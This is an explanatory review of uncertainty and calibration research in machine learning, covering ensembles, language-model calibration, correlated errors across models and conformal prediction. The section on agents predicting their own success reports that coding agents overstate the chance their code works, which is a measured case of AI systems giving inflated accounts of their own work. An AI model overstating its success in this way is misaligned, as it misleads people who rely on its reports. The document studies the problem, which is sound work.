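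*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses pairs to correct an existing model's probability and variance together. Adding a little random noise to the model's outputs makes the correction easier to estimate. The remaining error then shrinks roughly like 1/√n with n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs.

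Two answers per scan reveal only the average and variance of p* within a group. For example, p* might be 0.2 for half of the scans and 0.8 for the other half, or it might be 0 for 18%, 1 for another 18% and 0.5 for the rest. Both cases have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, and telling them apart would take four answers per scan. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number of answers, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with that number.

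### When the answer is a number

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regression. For a calibrated model, the predicted variance is the average noise in a group plus the variance of the true means within it. The noise in two independent measurements is unrelated, so their covariance is just the variance of the true means. To estimate it, the researchers sample an answer from the model, feed it back as an extra input, and measure how far the predicted mean moves.

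The first test of this method used 1,000 simulated inputs, each with two noisy measurements. The covariance stayed small within the range of the training data, even where the noise was greatest, and tripling the noise did not change it. Training on duplicated measurements instead made the covariance rise and fall with the noise.

They then trained a network on wind-tunnel measurements of a wing section at four air speeds and tested it at a lower one. The average covariance was about 13 times as high at the new speed, though it varied greatly between runs. In a third test, on drone noise, the average covariance rose by 139% for two-blade propellers when the network had trained on propellers with three to five blades. It rose by only 49% for three-blade propellers when the training data included both two and four blades, which makes sense because three lies between them.

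These results are encouraging but don't directly confirm the theory. The theorems assume a calibrated model, and Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems guarantee nothing outside the training data, where the largest increases occurred.

### The case for a single distribution

Cho puts both kinds of uncertainty into one distribution because he can't tell them apart in practice. For ordinary data, he is right that nobody can separate them without further assumptions, as the X-ray example shows. Both sides of the trick coin belong on his list of plausible answers as much as both sides of the fair one do.

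Jessica Hullman's blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* explains why the usual way of judging forecasts also favours this view. Someone who acts on a calibrated forecast alone can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. She also describes a proof by Viktor Bengs and colleagues that no loss function of the usual kind rewards honest reports of a model's uncertainty about its own probabilities. Training on pairs avoids this problem, because the pair is an observable outcome and the ordinary log score rewards honest forecasts of it. Hullman still sees value in separating the sources of uncertainty, for communicating beliefs and finding out what went wrong.

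Cho's starting problem is harder to fit into a single distribution. A protein design may have a 50% chance of passing a laboratory test because the test is erratic or because nobody has tried a similar design. A team that wants to learn from its experiments should prefer the design unlike any tried before, just as the player should start with the trick coin. The laboratory could also test a design twice, which would provide the pairs of results needed to tell the two cases apart.

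Bickford Smith and colleagues agree that the usual pair of terms causes confusion, but they would replace it with questions about decisions. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the action that looks best. This is the variance if the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the log score. They then ask how much a particular batch of new data would be expected to reduce that loss.

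With the log score, both coins have an uncertainty of 0.69. One toss is expected to reduce it by 0.69 for the trick coin and by nothing for the fair one. Calculating this reduction requires knowing how the first toss would change the forecast for the second, so it relies on the same joint forecast as the pair method. The decision view therefore keeps the useful part of the distinction without the claim that uncertainty comes in two fixed kinds.

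It also avoids asking what infinite data would reveal, a question Bickford Smith and colleagues consider of little practical use. They found that BALD, a popular measure of disagreement between possible models, is often a poor estimate of the uncertainty that more data would eventually remove, though many researchers read it that way. Yet choosing new training examples by BALD gave better results than choosing them by total entropy, which doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity. This may be because BALD follows the short-run gain in knowledge more closely.

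### Inputs that don't belong

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that the usual two terms, ignorance and ambiguity, omit a third, which they call domain uncertainty. For example, an animal classifier given a photograph of a house number has no right answer. They want p(x), the probability of encountering such an input, to accompany p(y|x). The product of the two is a joint distribution over inputs and answers, unlike Johnson and colleagues' joint distribution over two answers to the same input.

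When disagreement in an ensemble of M models is measured by entropy, it can't exceed log M, or 1.61 for five models, however strange the input. Errors that all the models share are the more serious problem, because they produce no disagreement at all. In a test of five CIFAR-10 networks, 20% of the test images were house numbers, but disagreement was not consistently higher for those images. Disagreement was also the worst of the measures tested for deciding which predictions to discard.

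Weighting the forecasts by the true p(x) gave much better results, but no deployed system would have the true p(x). Models that estimate p(x) for images have sometimes given unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. Aldomà and colleagues also concede that their joint distribution does not show whether high uncertainty comes from noise, the model or the input, so a user could learn from it that something is wrong but not what to do.

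### Questions that leave something out

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide uncertainty by its remedy. If a user asks "Who won the race?", the best response may be to ask which race. Let z be what the user actually meant, and p*_z the true distribution of answers once z is known. The expected log score of the model's forecast is then

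E_z[H(p*_z)] + E_z[KL(p*_z, p*)] + KL(p*, p_f).

The first term is the noise that remains even when the question is clear. The second, specification uncertainty, is the expected gain from asking what the user meant. The third is the model's own error. Three 50–50 forecasts can have entirely different causes even though each has an expected log score of 0.69.

| Case | Noise | Specification | Model error | Remedy |
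|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | Accept the odds or abstain |
| "Are you coming?", said to a friend half of the time | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask who is being addressed |
| Trick coin | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Toss it once |

Questions and answers alone can't separate the first two rows, so Vashurin and colleagues had a language model propose five clarifications of each question. If the clarifications leave out the race the user had in mind, the estimate of the second term can be too low. They measured how often an unclear question scores higher than a clear one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 1,971 trivia questions, specification uncertainty reached 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models used, while the best standard measure reached about 0.54 to 0.55. On passages with a key detail removed, it reached 0.77 to 0.79, but this was at most 0.04 above the best standard measure.

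The division was less helpful for spotting wrong answers to clear questions. The noise term was usually the best of the three at this, but total uncertainty, computed from the original question without clarifications, did better in all six comparisons. Someone who only needs to know when to distrust an answer would have done at least as well by following Cho and keeping a single distribution.

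## Language models and their shared errors

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of labels. Finding the language model's own distribution over answers, p_f(y|x), therefore requires first deciding which replies count as the same answer.

### Counting answers instead of wordings

A language model gives probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete reply. Asked for the capital of France, a model might reply "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15. The probability that it answers Paris is the sum over all such replies, here at least 0.80. In general,

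p_f(y|x) = Σ P(z|x), with the sum running over every reply z that means y.

Nobody can list all the possible replies, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For most kinds of question, another language model then reduced each reply to a short answer and grouped the answers that had the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.065. An answer with a probability of 0.02 is absent from 36% of such batches, so a prediction set built from sampled answers can omit it.

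As with the sentence about the digit of π, the probability of one particular wording is a poor guide to the probability of the answer. The two are equal only when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

The confidence a model states in words is another separate quantity. If a user asks how sure the model is and it replies "95%", that number is also generated text and need not match the 35 replies out of 50.

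### Why the counts might be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues define a model's confidence as the share of its answers that match the most common one, and test whether this confidence is calibrated. Their theory explains how calibration could arise even though nobody trains language models for it directly.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises the log score of each next token in existing text. The token scores add up to the log score of the whole text. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top answer 70% but is right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer until they total 60%, and raising the rest to match, would improve the expected log score by

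0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind would improve its score. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

The model has to carry out this reweighting one token at a time, starting with the first. In the example, every wording of the top answer, "Paris", should end up with 0.64 times its old probability, before rescaling. The model must therefore multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − 0.36g, where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end in the top answer. The factor is 0.64 for a token that always leads to "Paris", 0.82 for one that does so half of the time, and 1 for one that never does. The adjustment is easy if the model can readily work out g from the question and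 the words so far, but hard if the answer will emerge only after a page of calculation.

The link between calibration and reweighting has been fully proved. For the other two steps, Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker, related claims, so the explanation as a whole is a conjecture that experiments can test.

It predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer directly. Further training on example answers should do little harm to calibration because, like pretraining, it minimises the log score. Training on people's preferences between answers optimises something else, so it may destroy calibration. Step-by-step reasoning may also destroy it, because the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning starts.

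### Where calibration appears and where it fails

The tests covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset. The models came from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets included mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Among these models, accuracy and calibration were unrelated.

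Comparing three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters separates the effects of later training. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been through direct preference optimization and was significantly miscalibrated. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Tuned models were typically overconfident.

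Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers to a question was almost always right, but its share of the answers was well below 100%. Choosing the most common answer cancels out random slips, as averaging networks does, but those slips still lower its share. The share therefore poorly predicts whether the most common answer is right, though it is close to the chance that a single answer is right.

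Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated.

### Instruction tuning and chat templates

Most people use models that are trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) and that receive each question inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of the tuning and the template separately on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They used the token probabilities of the four option letters to compute the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options, not just the top one. The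 table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7. The template added another 2.7 points to the error and 1.1 to accuracy. The tuned models therefore chose the right answer more often but were worse at indicating how likely their answers were to be right. In each family, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one.

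Asking models to state their confidence did not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of its options given as the answer, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn. When the model had to choose from phrases such as "very low" and "somewhat high", the gap was 27 points. The same options appeared in both positions, so the position carried no information about which answer was correct. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining, but a stated confidence that depends on where the answer appears is a weak substitute for p_f.

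### Agents that predict their own success

The same overconfidence appears in longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After each attempt, a separate instance of the same model inspected the finished code, which it could not execute, and estimated the probability that the code was correct.

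| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to separate good code from bad. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure is rated as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and these reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

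Telling the reviewer to start by looking for bugs reduced the ECE from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered the estimates for working and broken code by about the same amount. Recalibrating that model's original estimates worked better, reducing its ECE to 1 point.

### Sampling a consistent error

When a model's stated confidence can't be trusted, a natural alternative is to ask the question many times and measure how often the answers agree, which is called self-consistency. More samples give a better estimate of the model's own distribution p_f(y|x), but not of the true distribution p*(y|x), because every sample comes from the same model. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.98, a thousand samples will give an estimate close to 0.98 but won't show that the answer is wrong.

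Models often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course sampled models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the samples in 77% of the tests, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%). Higher agreement among samples still went with higher accuracy for every model tested.

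For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every tester who tried them, even though each tester wrote their own prompt. Some GPQA answer keys may be wrong, which would inflate that figure.

A smaller check covered newer models, with ten samples on each of 48 questions. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

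Changing a question can reveal uncertainty that resampling the same question misses. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across all orders on only 56% of 48 questions, so some of its apparent confidence had depended on an option's position in the list.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging them removes the variance but leaves the bias. The biases were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

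### Comparing answers across models

Models from different developers differ in their data and training methods as well as their random seeds. Averaging their answer distributions gives a wider distribution p(y|x) that reflects more of the choices behind a model than an average over seeds does. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to look for confident errors. If we count two answers as either the same or different, their measures become

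disagreement with itself = 1 − Σ p_f(y|x)²

total disagreement = 1 − Σ p_f(y|x) q(y|x),

where q is the average distribution of the comparison models. For f1 in the first section, the disagreement with itself is 0.19. With f2 and f3 as the comparison models, the total is 0.57. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no disagreement with itself, but its total is high if the others answer differently. In practice Hamidieh and colleagues use a graded score for how similar two answers are in meaning.

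The experiments tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on ten tasks. Both methods used ten samples per question, taken either all from one model or two from each of the five. Total disagreement was better at ranking wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. Its AUROC was 0.15 higher on the multi-document questions of HotpotQA, 0.14 higher on the conversational questions of CoQA, and 0.13 higher on translation from German. With larger models on SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

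Hamidieh and colleagues found their method most useful where a question has a single right answer and correct models phrase it similarly. The gains were small on tasks such as TruthfulQA, where several answers can be acceptable and models' answers may differ even when each is correct.

A cheaper method needs no extra samples. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a second model reads the first model's answer, and the researchers compute how improbable it finds each token. For an answer of T tokens, the measure is

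exp(−(1/T) Σ log P₂(token | question and earlier tokens)),

where P₂ is the second model's probability. On MMLU, with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token uncertainty. In one pairing, where Qwen2.5 7B read the answers of OLMo 7B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.90. On TriviaQA with a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

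That comparison does not show an advantage over self-consistency. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that methods that generate additional answers can score higher, using 10 to 100 times as much computation.

High disagreement also does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and moved the options to different letters. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct option rather than the content of the question. Much of this pattern came from Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Even so, in one comparison, two larger models flagged Qwen2.5 7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

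### When different models make the same mistake

Total disagreement is zero if all the models give the same wrong answers. Language models share wrong answers far more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the pairs matched 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

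The chance figure assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If all models, when they err, choose one of three wrong options 70% of the time and the others 20% and 10%, models that choose independently will match 54% of the time. A popular wrong option could therefore explain much of the agreement without any special link between the models. This doesn't help a user much, because the models still agree on a wrong answer.

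Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One possible reason is that accurate models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key.

The evidence for newer models comes from smaller tests. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, adjusting the chance rate for each model's preference for certain answer letters. On questions that both models got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same option as GPT-4.1 71% of the time, against 38% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 50% of the time, against 27%, but on only 12 questions, too few to rule out chance. The three models in the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues forecast the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of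 the tasks before work began, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

### What agreement is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

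Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, only 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is instead 0.5, and they choose the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, then both are wrong on 12% of questions and 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Agreement is still good evidence that an answer is right, but someone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error more than fourfold.

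Choosing models from different families does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers that read true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The formula accounts for the small effect, since at an error rate of 20% the same drop in correlation reduces joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates reduces them to 4.2%.

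### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is an average over pairs of models.

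A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for anyone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average accuracy was 0.746. Without graded questions to identify the best model, using the vote would therefore have been better on average than picking a model at random. The vote fell short of the best model partly because it weighted weak and strong models equally.

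At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Free-form answers make lucky guesses much rarer, so they are a better test of whether every model can fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models are all wrong together on a fraction β of the questions, then no vote, and no system that picks one model's answer, can be right on more than 1 − β of them. Chen calls this limit the co-failure ceiling.

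| Questions | Models | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open mathematics problems | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA Diamond, free answers | not all 67 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The two GPQA rows use questions from the same set. Removing the answer options lowered average accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51 on the models and questions common to both tests, and revealed questions that no model could answer. The counts are small, and a wrong answer key or a grading mistake would also make it look as if every model had failed.

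Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong together, so they can't determine the ceiling on accuracy from choosing among the models' answers. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. With the same pairwise figures, all three are never wrong together if the number of wrong models is always zero or two, and they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions if the number is always one or three. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all the language models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed rate.

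Voting did not even reach the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Combining different models did help when they were about equally accurate. In one test, combining three such models was 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three samples from the best one.

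Choosing diverse models brings a similarly modest gain. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 15.4 for matched groups that answered the same number of questions. When at least four of five models had to agree, the difference almost disappeared (5.0 against 5.1).

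### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring the ceiling requires questions with known answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana describe a check that doesn't need them. It presents each model separately with a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

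In tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses errors that are consistent. If two models both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they pass, and only someone who can compare the numbers would notice the error.

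## Deciding which answers are plausible

A list of plausible answers needs a cutoff. One option is a minimum probability, such as the 0.10 used in the first section, but this works badly when many answers are equally good. If a sentence has 50 equally likely translations, each has a probability of 0.02, and the rule discards all of them.

### Counting the likelier answers

Cho looks instead at the answers that rank higher. Call their total probability the mass above y. Given a threshold τ between 0 and 1, he keeps an answer y if

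Σ p(y′|x) ≤ τ, with the sum running over every answer y′ that is strictly likelier than y.

Nothing ranks above the top answer, so the list always contains at least one answer. The rule keeps or drops tied answers together, so it keeps all 50 translations. Unless the list contains every possible answer, its total probability is more than τ, because the answers ranked above the most likely excluded answer have a total probability of more than τ. If p were the true distribution p*, a list with τ = 0.8 would contain the correct answer more than 80% of the time.

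The same post gives a recipe for finding the smallest τ that would keep an answer, which is to sort the answers by probability and add up the probabilities from the highest down to that answer's. This sum includes the answer's own probability, which the formula leaves out. In the average of f1, f2 and f3, which is (0.60, 0.25, 0.13, 0.02), B gets 0.60 from the formula and 0.85 from the recipe. With τ = 0.8, the formula keeps A and B, but the recipe keeps only A. Under f1, the recipe would keep nothing at the same τ, since A alone has 0.90. Cho describes the quantity in words as the mass of the predictions that are "more probable", which fits the formula.

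The table gives the mass above each answer and the list that the formula produces with τ = 0.8.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | A |
| f2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 | A, B |
| f3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 | A, C |
| Average of the three | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | A, B |
| f1 mixed with 20% uniform | 0 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | A, B |

Three equally good models give three different lists. The average narrowly leaves out C, which would return if τ were 0.85.

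### Longer lists and different lists

The last row is the mixture from the section on uncertainty from outside the model, with probabilities (0.77, 0.098, 0.074, 0.058). Its list is the same as the average's, but B is on the average's list because f2 gives it a high probability, and on the mixture's only because f1 gives it the second-highest probability. B would be on the mixture's list even if f2 and f3 had both given C a higher probability than B.

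Uniform mixing and a higher temperature both keep the model's order of answers, so they can only lengthen its list. A temperature of 2.5 turns f1 into about (0.57, 0.19, 0.15, 0.09), and the list becomes A, B and C. No adjustment that keeps this order can produce the list {A, C} from f1, because B always comes before C. Averaging f1 and f3 does produce it, because the average puts C (0.165) ahead of B (0.075).

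Cho's own proposal for calibration has the same limit. He suggests transforming the probabilities, without changing their order, so that the correct answer falls within the threshold as often as possible. Flattening the distribution until every answer was on the list would achieve this trivially, so he adds a penalty meant to keep the change small.

### Setting the cut-off from past errors

A simpler approach, called conformal prediction, leaves the distribution unchanged and chooses τ from experience. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method has four steps when the measure of error is the mass above the correct answer.

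1. Set aside n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. For each question, compute the mass above the correct answer. This is 0 if the top answer was correct.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the n values from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, list every answer with a mass above it of at most q.

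The last step is Cho's rule with τ = q.

Suppose nine held-out questions have values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.93, and a miss rate of 20% is acceptable. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth value, 0.70. If these values came from averaged forecasts, the list for the running example is A and B, because B has 0.60 above it, which is less than q, and C has 0.85, which is more than q.

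If the new question resembles the held-out ones, the value for its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when we sort all ten values together. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is at most q and the correct answer is on the list. In general, the chance that the list contains the correct answer, called the coverage, is at least 1 − α. If there are no ties, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

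Ties can push coverage above the target. If the top answer is right 95% of the time and the target is 90%, q will normally be 0, and lists with a single answer will have 95% coverage. One remedy is to add a random fraction u of the answer's own probability to the mass above it, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) describes. Setting u to 0 gives Cho's formula and 1 gives his recipe, so B's value in the average would fall between 0.60 and 0.85.

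Guaranteeing 90% coverage without listing every answer requires at least nine held-out questions, and guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 in their example. The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With a 90% target, the coverage from one particular set of 500 varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

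The guarantee holds even if the model is bad. It holds for f1, for the average and even for random numbers, although random numbers would need very long lists. We therefore cannot use coverage alone to judge whether p_f or a wider distribution is closer to p*. A better distribution gives shorter lists, or misses that are spread more evenly over different kinds of question.

### When new questions differ

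The guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the held-out ones. A cut-off chosen on clear photographs can be far too low for cloudy ones, for the same reason that a temperature fitted on clear photographs failed on cloudy ones.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mismatch with language models by choosing the cut-off on one academic subject and using it on another. They scored each answer's reliability by combining how often the model gave it with how much seeing the question raised its probability at each layer of the network. Averaged over five models, the miss rate was 11.9%, against 14.4% for an earlier conformal method, and the lists were shorter (1.80 answers instead of 2.17). They present this as an empirical improvement and do not claim it restores the guarantee.

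### Coverage on average and case by case

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and their lists contain the correct answer 99% of the time, while the lists for the other 20% contain it only 54% of the time. Overall coverage is still 90%, but a user who asks mostly hard questions would find the right answer missing almost half the time.

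The method of ranking answers affects how much the error rate differs between groups of questions. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a version that keeps every answer above a minimum probability chosen from held-out questions. It gives the shortest lists on average, but tends to leave out the correct answer too often on hard groups of questions and too rarely on easy ones. Using cumulative probability reduces this imbalance but can't remove it when the model's probabilities are wrong. An analyst who knows the groups in advance can choose a separate cut-off for each, provided every group has enough held-out questions.

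Javanmardi and colleagues measured the unevenness directly. Like Johnson and colleagues, they used human label frequencies for CIFAR-10 images as p*, so they could calculate each list's chance of containing a randomly chosen person's label. Lists built from an ensemble, without a conformal step, had 90% coverage overall, but coverage reached 90% for only 52% of the images. Many of the others may have fallen only slightly short. Each list is built to have exactly 90% coverage by the ensemble's estimate, so if that estimate is even slightly too high, the true coverage is below 90%.

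### Lists from several models

Their method looks for the shortest list of answers whose total probability reaches the target under every member of the ensemble, instead of averaging the members. That list also reaches the target under every weighted average of the members, and the set of all these averages is a credal set. With a target of 80% in the running example, A and B are not enough, because f3 gives them a total of only 0.69. The shortest list that reaches 80% under all three models is A, B and C.

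The method can shorten this list by including some answers at random. It includes each answer y with probability b(y), and chooses these probabilities to minimise the expected length Σ b(y) while keeping Σ b(y) p_fm(y|x) at 0.8 or more for each model fm. Here A is always on the list, B is on it 79% of the time and C 43% of the time, so the expected length is 2.22.

If p* is a weighted average of the members, the list is certain to reach the target for that question. But an error shared by all the members can put p* outside the set. If D is the only correct answer, the list never includes it.

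Javanmardi and colleagues therefore added a conformal step, in which they raised the level that the list must reach under every member until 90% of held-out items had a true coverage of at least 90%. The table compares results before and after this correction on CIFAR-10, ChaosNLI (judgements about whether one sentence follows from another) and QualityMRI (medical scans).

| Data | Possible answers | Share of items reaching 90% | Average length |
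|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 52%, then 90% | 1.09, then 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 61%, then 91% | 2.00, then 2.40 |
| QualityMRI | 2 | 33%, then 94% | 1.36, then 1.93 |

The correction worked on all three datasets, but on the medical scans it did so by listing both possible answers nearly every time. It also needs several human labels for every held-out item. With only one label per item, it changed nothing on CIFAR-10, though it worked almost as well on ChaosNLI.

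A stronger assurance can make lists much longer. In another experiment, the researchers built sets of distributions that contained p* for a chosen share of CIFAR-10 images. The average list had 6.55 of the ten labels when that share was 90%, and 1.72 when it was 80%.

For numerical answers, the list becomes an interval. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) starts with many parameter settings drawn from a Bayesian posterior, each of which gives a 90% interval. It discards the most extreme endpoints and takes the range that remains. It then measures how far the correct answers to held-out examples fall outside this range, and uses this to widen or narrow every interval by the same amount. One variant discards fewer endpoints when an input is far from the training examples, so its intervals are wider where data are sparse.

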